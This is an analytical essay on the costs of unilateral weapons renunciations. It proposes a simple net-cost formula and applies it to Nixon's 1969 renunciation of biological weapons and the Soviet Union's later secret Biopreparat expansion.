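# Unilateral weapons renunciations and what they cost the states that made them

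## What unilateral renunciation means and how its cost can be counted

States have sometimes given up a weapon, or promised not to use it first, while their rivals kept theirs. Critics say this invites exploitation, because the rival keeps an option the state has given up. Defenders say that states lose little and sometimes gain, since they usually have other means of defence and the step can save money, earn goodwill or lead rivals to reciprocate.

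Game theory can express the critics' worry precisely. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) modelled arms competition with two simple games in which each state either cooperates (disarms) or defects (arms). In both games, a state does worst when it has disarmed and the others have not. Officials have long reasoned this way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on railways near the Persian-Afghan border, which ranked a Russian line with no British one as much worse for Britain than two competing lines. The memo left out the possibility that neither side would build.

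Defenders reply partly with history. Many negotiations became possible only because one side had first acted alone, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Forms of Arms Control*. The rest of their reply concerns how much loss a state can withstand. Jervis argued that a state has a margin of time, and need not match its rivals' arms in peacetime, if it can survive being cheated or if no surprise attack can destroy it. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, Americans disagreed about how large the loss would be, which general opinions about restraint could not have settled. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

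### Three kinds of renunciation

A unilateral renunciation is a state's decision to give up a weapon, or a use of it, without requiring rivals to do the same. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, define "unilateral initiatives" in nearly the same way and include temporary steps as well as lasting ones. The state may hope for a reply, but the step is unilateral because it doesn't depend on one. The step can also be partial. The article *Unilateral Initiatives* distinguishes the complete disarmament of one side from a strategy of limited moves, which a state explains to its enemy beforehand and keeps small enough that the enemy can still reciprocate.

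The clearest kind of renunciation is destroying a capability. The state destroys its stock and closes or converts the factories, as the United States did with biological weapons after 1969, and would need time and money to rebuild what it had.

A state that makes a no-first-use pledge keeps its nuclear weapons but promises to use them only in reply to a nuclear attack, sometimes with stated exceptions. What it loses depends on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect a retaliation that outweighs any gain. Without the pledge, the state can try to deter a conventional invasion with a nuclear threat. The pledge gives up that threat, at least if anyone believes it. The state can still threaten to answer a nuclear attack if it has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. If it has no such force, it may lose its weapons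 before it can use them. It also matters whether the attacker believes the threat to retaliate. Kavka noted in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that writers on strategy often hold that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really intends to retaliate.

A state can also join a treaty that its rivals stay out of. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. For a member's security, the army across the border matters most. If that army's government has not joined, the member's restraint is effectively unilateral, however many other states belong to the treaty. A treaty may include a legal right to withdraw, which gives the state a hedge in case the renunciation proves a mistake. Defensive research is another hedge.

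Disarmament in return for assurances is a borderline case. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and received security promises from states that kept their own. No state matched the step weapon for weapon, so in that sense it was unilateral, but the promises make it look more like a trade. The same accounting can cover such a trade, but it should allow for timing. The weapons leave within a few years, while the promises have to hold for decades, and a state that has already disarmed has little left to bargain with if they fail.

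### A five-part account of cost

Whether a renunciation was worth making depends on five things: how much value the state lost after allowing for substitutes, how its rivals responded, how long it would take to rebuild the weapons, how much money it saved, and what it gained diplomatically.

Net cost = p × (V − S) × T + R − M − D

Here p is the chance, in any one year, that the state faces a crisis in which it needs the weapon. V is the weapon's value in that crisis, and S is the value of the best substitute, meaning another weapon or method that does all or part of the same job. T is the number of years the state would take to rebuild. R is the harm that rivals do because of the renunciation, M is the money saved and D is the diplomatic return. The total is the state's net loss from the renunciation, so a negative total means a net gain.

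"Need" includes deterrence as well as use. If a weapon would have deterred an attack, the state needed it, even if the weapon would never have been fired.

Rebuilding time matters because governments can change their minds. If a state sees danger coming and starts to rebuild, it goes without the weapon only until the new one is ready, and T measures that gap. If the danger comes without warning, the gap is the whole length of the renunciation, past and future, so T has to be larger. Sceptics of arms control strongly emphasise rebuilding time. A speaker from an American think tank complained in NIPP's *Proceedings September 2025* (2025) that decades of arms control had left the United States without credible tactical nuclear weapons, enough missile defence, or the infrastructure to fix this in a reasonable time.

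R can be negative because a rival that feels safer may build less. Jervis thought that states with low levels of arms are less likely to threaten others. M varies widely by kind of renunciation. Total military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), but a no-first-use pledge saves almost nothing by itself because the weapons stay in service.

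Both R and D depend on whether others believe the state has done what it said, which they check through verification. Bidgood and Revill point out that unilateral measures typically come without agreed inspections, so rivals rely on their own satellites and other intelligence unless the state chooses to show them what it has done. Showing them carries risks, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, though it had nothing to hide, obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the access in its efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

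As an example with invented numbers, suppose a state gives up a weapon that would prevent $500 billion of damage in a crisis, that such a crisis has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and that rebuilding the weapon would take ten years.

| | Poor substitute | Good substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the weapon in a crisis (V) | 500 | 500 |
| Value of the substitute (S) | 100 | 450 |
| Expected loss: 2% × (V − S) × 10 years | 80 | 10 |
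| Harm from rivals' response (R) | 10 | 10 |
| Money saved (M) | 20 | 20 |
| Diplomatic return (D) | 15 | 15 |
| Net cost | 55 | −15 |

The columns differ only in the substitute, and the better one turns a loss of 55 into a gain of 15. The state breaks even when the substitute is worth 375, or three quarters as much as the weapon. Faster rebuilding can also turn the loss into a gain. With the poor substitute but a rebuilding time of two years, the expected loss falls from 80 to 16 and the net cost from 55 to −9, so even a cheap hedge can have a large effect.

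Nobody knows the real values this precisely, and putting a diplomatic return in dollars is partly a fiction, but the arithmetic still helps locate a disagreement. Philosophers used a simpler version in the 1980s. Lackey's *Immoral Risks* (1985) compared deaths under American nuclear deterrence with deaths under unilateral American nuclear disarmament. He had argued that a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Measured in lives, deterrence is then better only if the two-sided war is more than fifteen times less likely than the one-sided attack. Lackey did not believe it was, and concluded against deterrence. Someone who thought it twenty times less likely could accept his casualty ratio and reach the opposite conclusion. His comparison also counts only lives, though he acknowledged that many people worry instead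 about nuclear blackmail of a disarmed country, which belongs under rivals' response in the five-part account.

McMahan (1986) made a related argument that a policy which makes a very bad outcome less likely can be better even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome somewhat more likely. McMahan favoured unilateral nuclear disarmament by the United States combined with non-nuclear defence. Much depends on how well non-nuclear defence would work as a substitute for nuclear weapons.

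### What would have happened anyway

R contains only the harm that rivals do *because of* the renunciation. If a rival would have armed anyway, its arming does not belong in R, even if it is alarming and expensive to answer. It is easy to count such arming by mistake. *The Lost Art*, a report from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, complains that Russia and China kept expanding their nuclear arsenals while the United States mostly replaced its own weapons like for like. That may well be true, and it is evidence against the hope that restraint alone would persuade them to stop, but it does not show that they would have built less if the United States had built more.

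The error can make a net gain look like a net cost. In the good-substitute column above, if the rival's build-up does 40 of harm, 30 of which would have happened anyway, the correct R is 10 and the state gains 15. An observer who attributes all 40 to the renunciation gets a net cost of 15 and calls the renunciation a failure.

Counting the cost therefore requires an estimate of the build-up that would have happened anyway. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) addresses the same problem with treaties and suggests two rough baselines: the situation on the day of signing, or a projection of the earlier year-to-year trend. Either works for a rival. If its arsenal grew by 5% a year both before and after the renunciation, there is little change to explain. Both baselines are unreliable when the country itself changes. The strategic arms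 treaty START cut nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40%. These cuts look like a sharp break with the earlier trend, but the Soviet political system that produced that trend had ceased to exist.

Defenders of restraint make their own version of the error when they cite the absence of war, which is weak evidence that a renunciation was harmless. If the chance of a crisis is 2% a year, ten years pass without one about 82% of the time. If a renunciation was a serious blunder that doubled the chance to 4% a year, ten years would still pass without a crisis about 66% of the time. An observer who initially thought "harmless" and "doubled the danger" equally likely should therefore put the probability of "harmless" at only about 55% after a quiet decade. A rival can also extract concessions from a weaker state without a war. Conversely, a war that does follow may have had other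 causes.

### The selection effect

States mostly choose to give up weapons they already value little. Because of this selection effect, future renunciations may cost more than past ones appear to have cost. Most historical cases belong in the right-hand column of the invented example, so their average cost is a poor guide to the cost of giving up a weapon with no good substitute.

Downs and colleagues illustrated the problem with school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras whose rehearsals she has cut make no more mistakes than the others, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals now play easier pieces. States likewise pick treaties they can comply with. SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement between the superpowers, froze land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and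 it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II required reductions in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Compliance with such terms is poor evidence about what happens when a state gives up something it wants.

Williams (2026) argues in *Disarmament by Replacement* that states have repeatedly given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never ones they still valued, and that a successor weapon often makes this easier by doing the old one's job better. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that most states have agreed to do without chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because chemical weapons are worth less to the states that own them. Lamberth and Scharre also cite the political scientist James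 Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare."

Scholars dispute how far selection undermines the evidence. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) framed the test as a counterfactual: if a treaty constrains its members, a state that signed would have complied less had it not signed. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can do both, attracting states already inclined to comply and then holding them to it. That seems right, so evidence of selection does not prove that a renunciation changed nothing.

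Statistics can narrow the question somewhat. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join, and estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. But researchers can match states only on traits they can observe, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it, so some of the gap may still reflect who chose to join. A single renunciation has no matched group to compare it with. The cost of restraint is therefore easier to see in the few states that gave up a weapon they still valued, or later wanted one back, than in the many that gave up weapons they had stopped wanting.

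## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 to 1972

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. American intelligence knew very little about Soviet biological weapons. Officials had argued for six months about what the country stood to lose, and the government later declassified many of their papers and minutes. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints many of these, with comments that tend to favour the military's side. Because of these records, it is easier to assess what the United States lost than it is for most other renunciations.

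### The arsenal in 1969

The American stock included a small quantity of lethal agents, as well as agents for making people temporarily ill and for destroying crops. An inventory that Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird sent Nixon in July 1970 listed 220 pounds of anthrax, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) in the policy review, told other officials that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. He also described an incapacitating agent that would cause a high fever within two to four days and keep victims ill for a week or ten days. Mauroni thinks this was probably brucellosis bacteria.

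Biological agents decay, so the stocks needed constant replacement. For wheat rust, a fungus that attacks crops, the government had to replace 16 tons a year at a cost of $800,000, according to an October 1969 summary by staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. The government had stopped replacing stocks until the review was over, so the arsenal was already losing strength before Nixon made his decision. Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced the agents, and the Army had its biological laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

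The United States had renounced the first use of lethal biological agents but kept the option of using incapacitating and anti-crop agents first. Only the president could authorise the use of any biological agent. The NSC staff complained that the country had no coherent policy for deciding what its chemical and biological programmes should contain.

Officials quoted costs for different parts of the programme, so the yearly total has to be estimated. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the NSC that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year and that 80% of the programme was research, development and testing. Laird put biological research at about $20 million a year. The figures are consistent if Wheeler's $7 million excluded research. In that case the programme would have cost about $27 million a year, with research making up 74% of it, close to Wheeler's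 80%. If the $7 million had covered everything, research alone would have cost nearly three times the total.

Critics and officials usually grouped biological and chemical weapons together as "CBW". A combined budget overstates what Nixon saved, because he kept the chemical arsenal, which was far larger, at about 30,000 tons of agent. He could have saved only the biological part of the budget, about $27 million.

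### The policy review

Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of both programmes. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed, and on 28 May he ordered a study in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). The study was to cover the foreign threat, the weapons' usefulness, testing and stockpiling. It was also to consider the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the United States had signed but never ratified.

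The president's panel of scientific advisers studied biological weapons that summer and opposed them. In October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to accept the panel's conclusions that the United States should renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying materials for it and destroy its stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, had also given him studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use.

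The scientists argued, in part, that biological weapons were too slow for retaliation. People infected in an attack would not fall ill at once, so the government might not immediately know that an attack had happened. DuBridge thought incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two. The counterattack would then need its own incubation period before it hurt anyone. The weapons were also unreliable, because nobody could confidently predict how far an agent would spread or how many people it would disable. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, said there was little data even for an attack on an island, which was the military's favourite example. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, the weapons would probably add little to the deaths nuclear weapons had already caused.

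Although the weapons were unreliable, they could probably have killed a great many civilians. The NSC staff wrote that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles. Another official in the review cited American experiments suggesting that germs would be extremely effective in air-conditioned buildings, and Vannoy thought they would work well against civilians. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the programme, says the programme had "finally reached fruition" when Nixon ended it. These claims are compatible with the scientists' case, because commanders still could not count on the weapons to achieve a particular military result at a particular time, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for threatening civilians.

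The Pentagon answered late, with two incompatible positions. In August Laird told the assistant secretary in charge to include the views of every interested part of the department and to consult him, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the documents. By September the department was behind schedule, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. Laird's office finished a summary report on 8 October and recommended biological research for defence only. On 17 October Wheeler sent Laird the position of the Joint Chiefs, who opposed a no-first-use declaration and wanted vigorous research to maintain both offensive and defensive capabilities.

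Laird's main demand was that biological and chemical weapons be treated separately. Since the summer he had been telling his staff to drop the term "CBW". He believed that people who opposed germ weapons ended up opposing chemical weapons too, and he wanted to keep the chemical ones. On 17 November he told Kissinger by telephone that biological research was defensible but that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone."

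By then the Chiefs were isolated. At a meeting on 30 October Kissinger asked whether everyone else opposed them, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department replied that his department would recommend opposing them. Spiers chaired the panel that wrote the government's formal answer to NSSM 59. That answer, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), went to the NSC on 10 November. A week later Kissinger told Nixon that every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured research for defence only, and he recommended that option.

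### Wheeler's case for keeping the weapons

The NSC met on 18 November. Wheeler argued that the biological weapons were valuable mainly as a deterrent, and that if deterrence failed they gave the United States a modest ability to retaliate in kind. Without them it would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, which risked escalation. No ally had a programme that could fill the gap. Keeping the weapons cost little. Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but reactivating it after a closure would take two to three years. The United States also had no good way of verifying what its enemies had. Wheeler admitted that he did not know what the Soviets possessed, only that they were interested, and he thought it would be a catastrophe to be unable to respond. The Chiefs therefore wanted to keep the existing stockpile and the option of producing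 more.

Laird denied that the weapons deterred anyone. A threat to retaliate in kind works best when the victim can identify the attacker and reply quickly, and after a germ attack the victim might be unable to do either. Laird had conceded in an earlier press statement that tracing such an attack would not always be possible. If the attacker were known, the United States could threaten it with nuclear weapons, which every potential enemy already feared.

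Mauroni considers the nuclear argument insufficient. He asks whether the United States would really have used nuclear weapons because an enemy had used biological weapons against its troops. The doubt is reasonable, and an enemy might have shared it. But DuBridge argued at the meeting that chemical weapons would be a better reply than nuclear ones. They act quickly and their effects are easier to predict. As long as the country kept them, a president would still have an option between conventional and nuclear retaliation, so the gap Wheeler described was much smaller than he made it sound.

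Nobody refuted Wheeler on verification. In October Vannoy had said that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether another country could produce biological weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. But this uncertainty was a better argument for defences than for a stockpile, because vaccines and detectors would help against a secret Soviet programme whether or not the United States had biological weapons of its own. The NSC staff had reached much the same view, writing that the country could do little about a clandestine attack beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices.

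Wheeler gave way during the meeting, saying that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research programme. The minutes record no explicit bargain, but he probably thought it worth giving up a few hundred pounds of biological agents to protect thousands of tons of nerve gas. The Chiefs wanted chemical weapons for deterrence and wanted some of them stationed in Germany, and Kissinger had already recommended both. Laird warned that the country was close to losing its chemical capability altogether.

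### Nixon's motives

Nixon accepted Laird's reasoning. He told the meeting that the two subjects had become mixed up and needed separating, and the first item of his formal decision abolished the term "CBW". The tactic worked only partly. A military procurement act became law on 19 November, the day after the meeting. According to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), it restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of both biological agents and lethal chemical agents. Mauroni adds that the act ended funding for delivery systems designed specifically for either kind of agent. He blames the slow modernisation of chemical weapons in the following years on Congress's failure to distinguish the two.

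Vietnam was the other domestic problem. American forces there used tear gas together with conventional weapons, and many governments considered this a breach of the Geneva Protocol. Nixon wanted to keep using the gas and still look cooperative, and renouncing germ weapons let him do both. DuBridge had recommended heavy publicity to overcome public cynicism about American policy. According to Wampler, the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

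A third motive was to discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons. The NSC staff believed that virtually any industrial nation could make biological agents, and the officials who met on 30 October agreed that a country could acquire them before it could acquire nuclear weapons. Germ weapons therefore threatened to become a "poor man's atomic bomb", a label that people also gave to chemical weapons, as Mauroni notes. A nuclear power gains little from such a weapon and loses a good deal if dozens of weaker states acquire it. An American programme would have helped to convince those states that the weapons worked. This is a good argument for the renunciation, but there is less evidence that it persuaded Nixon. He said publicly that he hoped the American example would contribute to peace, and the minutes of 18 November contain no discussion of proliferation.

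### The hedges

The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, set out Nixon's formal decision, and Kissinger signed it on the day of the announcement. It renounced all methods of biological warfare, including incapacitating agents, and confined American programmes to research for defensive purposes. The memorandum, which was top secret, also stated that this "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" needed to determine what defences the country required. In public, Nixon described the remaining research as defensive measures "such as immunization and safety measures" and did not mention offensive aspects.

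The exception was made because a laboratory cannot test a vaccine or a detector without some of the agent. Vannoy had gone further, arguing that the United States needed offensive weapons to test its defences. Other officials looked for a workable boundary. McRae proposed leaving out the engineering development that makes quick production possible, and the CIA's representative suggested that defensive researchers would not prepare for mass production. Both tests depend on what a laboratory is preparing to do, which an outsider can rarely see. Kissinger asked whether offensive research for defensive purposes would be consistent with a biological weapons ban that Britain had proposed that July, and Spiers said it would not.

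Nixon also told the CIA to keep watching foreign biological programmes and ordered an annual review of the American one. These safeguards were weak at first. In the first review, officials described intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes as inadequate and asked for it to have higher priority. The strongest safeguards were the chemical and nuclear arsenals, which he kept.

He turned down another hedge, keeping the existing plant ready for production, which would have preserved much of Wheeler's 30-day head start. According to Kissinger's briefing for the October meeting, published by the State Department as *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, the country could quickly produce agents for offensive use if it kept a research base and had that plant ready. Vannoy had said that Pine Bluff spent about $5 million a year making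 agents for research, so readiness would not have been expensive. But the NSC staff had warned that a defence-only policy would not be credible until the government settled what to do with Pine Bluff, the stockpiles and the secrecy at Fort Detrick. A germ factory on standby would have looked very much like a germ weapons programme and made the renunciation harder to believe.

### The dispute over toxins

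Nixon's announcement had not mentioned toxins, so within weeks the government had to decide whether it had renounced them. Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, such as the botulinum toxin that causes botulism, but they do not reproduce or spread from person to person. The *New York Times* soon reported that agencies disagreed about whether toxins were chemical or biological weapons. According to Wampler, the American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal enterotoxin, which incapacitates people. The Joint Chiefs thought only the enterotoxin deserved further research.

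The military had a good scientific case for keeping toxins. At a meeting on 29 January 1970, McRae argued that an agent that does not replicate should count as chemical, a position DuBridge had already taken. Kissinger asked what a toxin was, then brought out the difficulty. Toxins resembled chemical weapons in their effects, but the United States could make them in quantity only from living organisms. A factory making botulinum toxin this way has to grow bacteria in bulk, much as a germ weapons factory would. A foreign observer who learned of such a plant would have had no particular reason to believe that the bacteria were only an intermediate step.

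Officials gave Nixon a choice between a full toxin programme, a programme limited to toxins that chemists could synthesise, and research for defence only. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard explained in February that the United States could not yet make toxins synthetically, so the second option would have preserved the principle of keeping toxin weapons more than the ability to make them. Laird wanted research into synthesis, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of producing toxins either biologically or synthetically. Nixon chose defensive research only and gave up toxin weapons however they were made. The White House announced the decision on 14 February and issued a formal directive, NSDM 44, six days later.

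He gave up little, since even the Chiefs saw no future in most of the stock. Keeping it would have raised the suspicion that the Pentagon had just relabelled part of its germ programme as chemical, and so cast doubt on the whole renunciation. Where outsiders cannot inspect, a promise is easier to believe if it also covers activities that look like the forbidden one, even when they are technically different. The state then gives up more than the weapon itself, and the added loss would be greater if the related technology were useful.

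### The destruction of the stocks

DuBridge wanted the government to publicise the weapons' destruction so that other countries would believe in the policy. The United States destroyed its military stockpile over the three years after the announcement. In 1972 it joined more than 100 other states in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned possession of the weapons but had only weak verification.

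The destruction was not quite complete. In 1975 the Church Committee, a Senate investigation, examined a secret CIA store that had survived Nixon's orders. It held 100 grams of anthrax, shellfish toxin and several other agents, including smallpox. The anthrax was about a thousandth of the amount on Laird's inventory, too little to affect the military balance. The discovery was still damaging, because it showed that a president could order a weapon destroyed and his own agencies might keep some of it. A foreign government that read the hearings could not be sure this was the only exception.

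### Money, rebuilding time and value lost

Laird planned to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million. With the $7 million for agents and delivery systems, the saving came to up to $17 million a year. Some of that spending would have moved to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, because Laird proposed to hand it Fort Detrick and the Pine Bluff production plant. Even the full $17 million was trivial by military standards, since officials estimated in the same review that preparing for full-scale chemical retaliation would cost at least $2–3 billion.

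Rebuilding time rose from 30 days to two or three years. When a State Department official suggested using commercial drug plants, Vannoy replied that they lacked the necessary controls and packaging, though he conceded that converting them in wartime might shorten the delay. He thought developing delivery and packaging systems would be as difficult as making the agents. The estimate is therefore rough, and it assumes that scientists with the right experience would still be available. In the five-part account, expected loss grows in proportion to rebuilding time, so the longer delay made it 24 to 36 times larger, which would matter a great deal for a weapon with no good substitute.

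The United States had good substitutes for biological weapons. Nuclear weapons could do the strategic job faster and more predictably, and chemical weapons could do most of the battlefield job. The main exception was incapacitating germs, which had no effective chemical equivalent in the American arsenal. The military imagined using them to capture an island without killing everyone on it, but the NSC staff thought they would help only in a first strike on a poorly prepared enemy that could not escalate. Kissinger doubted that they were even humane, remarking that the existing agent would kill anyone who didn't have two nurses. Even without Nixon's decision, the arsenal had poor prospects, because Congress had just cut off money for new delivery systems. The value lost was probably close to zero, as one would expect from the selection effect.

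That estimate depends on the substitutes remaining available. Vannoy had warned in October that a strict nuclear arms control agreement might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological force that it could not match. Deep nuclear cuts would have made the abandoned biological weapons more valuable, and giving up chemical weapons would have removed the other main substitute. The United States lost little by renouncing biological weapons in 1969 partly because it kept its nuclear and chemical weapons.

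## The secret Soviet programme and whether it harmed the United States

The United States gave up very little of military value in 1969, so any judgement of Nixon's decision depends largely on what the Soviet Union did next. About two years later, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme, which they continued for two decades, mostly in breach of a treaty that banned it. The expansion is a very strong example for critics of unilateral restraint, but it counts against the renunciation only if the renunciation helped to cause it or left the United States less able to cope with it.

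### A treaty without inspections

In July 1969, when diplomats were still negotiating over biological and chemical weapons together, Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed the separation until 1971, and the two superpowers then settled the final text. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to a congressional committee, says that they removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in a 2009 study of Nixon's decision for the National Defense University, disagree with him about the verification provisions. The final Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

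Nixon's decision made the treaty easy for the United States to accept, because the treaty banned only what the country had already given up. Tucker and Mahan point out that this also weakened the American incentive to demand verification. A government that gives up its weapons in exchange for a rival's promise has good reason to ask for proof that the rival is keeping it. But by 1971 the United States was destroying its weapons anyway. It could benefit from a Soviet promise without giving up anything more in return, so it had little reason to hold out for inspectors.

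How much this harmed the United States depends on whether the Soviet Union would have let inspectors in. Soviet governments refused foreign inspection of their military sites for most of the Cold War. Even in September 1992, when Russia was much weaker and had already admitted to the programme, it promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological laboratories but did not follow through. According to Leitenberg, Russian negotiators obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996, and the three main laboratories stayed closed. The Soviet Union is very unlikely to have opened them in 1971, when it was preparing to expand the programme. If the United States had insisted on inspections, the most likely result would have been no treaty.

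The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, doubts the common claim that verification was technically impossible. He argues that inspectors might not be able to tell offensive research from defensive research, but that tons of anthrax are much harder to hide. By renouncing its weapons, the United States therefore gave up a small chance of getting valuable inspections.

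### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes this partly to senior officers who thought nuclear weapons had made germs unnecessary. Soviet biology was also in a poor state because, until 1964, the government had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with false theories of heredity, and suppressed ordinary genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, later claimed that the military command had considered closing it.

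Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist in his thirties, did most to revive the Soviet biological weapons programme. He had risen quickly in the Communist Party and became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, its ruling committee. He knew that Western biologists were moving towards genetic engineering (altering an organism's genes directly), and he wanted the money to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the country needed the new methods for biological weapons. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected. He had heard about the memorandum from colleagues but had not read it.

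Ovchinnikov is also supposed to have said that the party would give nothing for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure he really said it. But almost all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed for their 2012 history of the programme named Ovchinnikov as the person who had won its political backing.

He needed a military ally, because the Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the General Staff. General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor, had directed biological warfare for the General Staff since the 1950s. Some of his colleagues complained that the programme wasn't solving any military problem, and genetic engineering gave Smirnov a new answer to them.

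Leitenberg dates the approval of the secret Soviet programme to the end of 1971, while Zilinskas places it only between 1969 and 1971. A top secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that answered to the military. The Soviet Union's large existing industry, which grew microbes to make drugs and food supplements, gave it good cover.

The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, by Leitenberg's count, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief before he defected in 1992, testified in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998) that more than 60,000 people worked in the programme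 at its height. Leitenberg found that the stockpiles of 1990 still contained only strains developed by older methods, although the programme had received its money because of genetic engineering.

### Whether the renunciation caused the expansion

Timing alone cannot establish whether Nixon's announcement caused the Soviet programme to expand. The programme was stagnant before the announcement and grew enormously after it, but there was another possible cause. On 22 November 1969, three days before Nixon spoke, *Nature* published a paper on the isolation of a group of bacterial genes. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov's at the Academy of Sciences, later recalled it as one of the events that turned him towards molecular biology.

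The arguments Soviet officials used are better evidence. Ovchinnikov probably told them that Soviet biology was falling behind and that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new germs. Both arguments would have been at least as persuasive if the United States had kept its weapons. The American programme had been a justification for the Soviet one before 1969. Zilinskas cites a secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological effort and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Nixon's decision may have made Smirnov's task harder, because officers who thought the weapons useless could now say that the Americans agreed.

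A better argument for blaming the renunciation is that it offered the Soviet Union a monopoly. A secret weapon is more valuable if the enemy has nothing similar and has stopped thinking hard about defence. Zilinskas believes that the prospect of surprising the United States was crucial to the Soviet military's case for the programme. But for Soviet officers who thought the Americans were still making biological weapons, keeping up was an equally good reason to expand. If the United States had kept its arsenal, the Soviet Union could not have hoped for a monopoly, but it would have had more reason to match the Americans.

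Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision. The old programme provided an institutional base, and the civilian industry provided cover. Biologists lobbied for the money, and the military wanted any technology the West had. The General Staff thought the new weapons might be decisive in a war with the United States or China, and the leadership expected to keep the programme secret. The renunciation is not on the list, although he treats Soviet distrust of it as important. The renunciation probably made little difference. In the five-part account, someone who saw a 10% chance that the expansion would not have happened without the renunciation should add only a tenth of the expansion's harm to R.

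### Why Soviet officials did not believe Nixon

The United States tried to show that it had stopped. Reporters watched it destroy the stocks, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons buildings that were to become cancer laboratories. The Army had changed little in the building they saw, and the conversion had hardly begun. Petrovsky later complained that the visit had been superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because an idle laboratory shows only that work has stopped there. The Soviets theorized that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which no tour of a closed weapons plant could have disproved.

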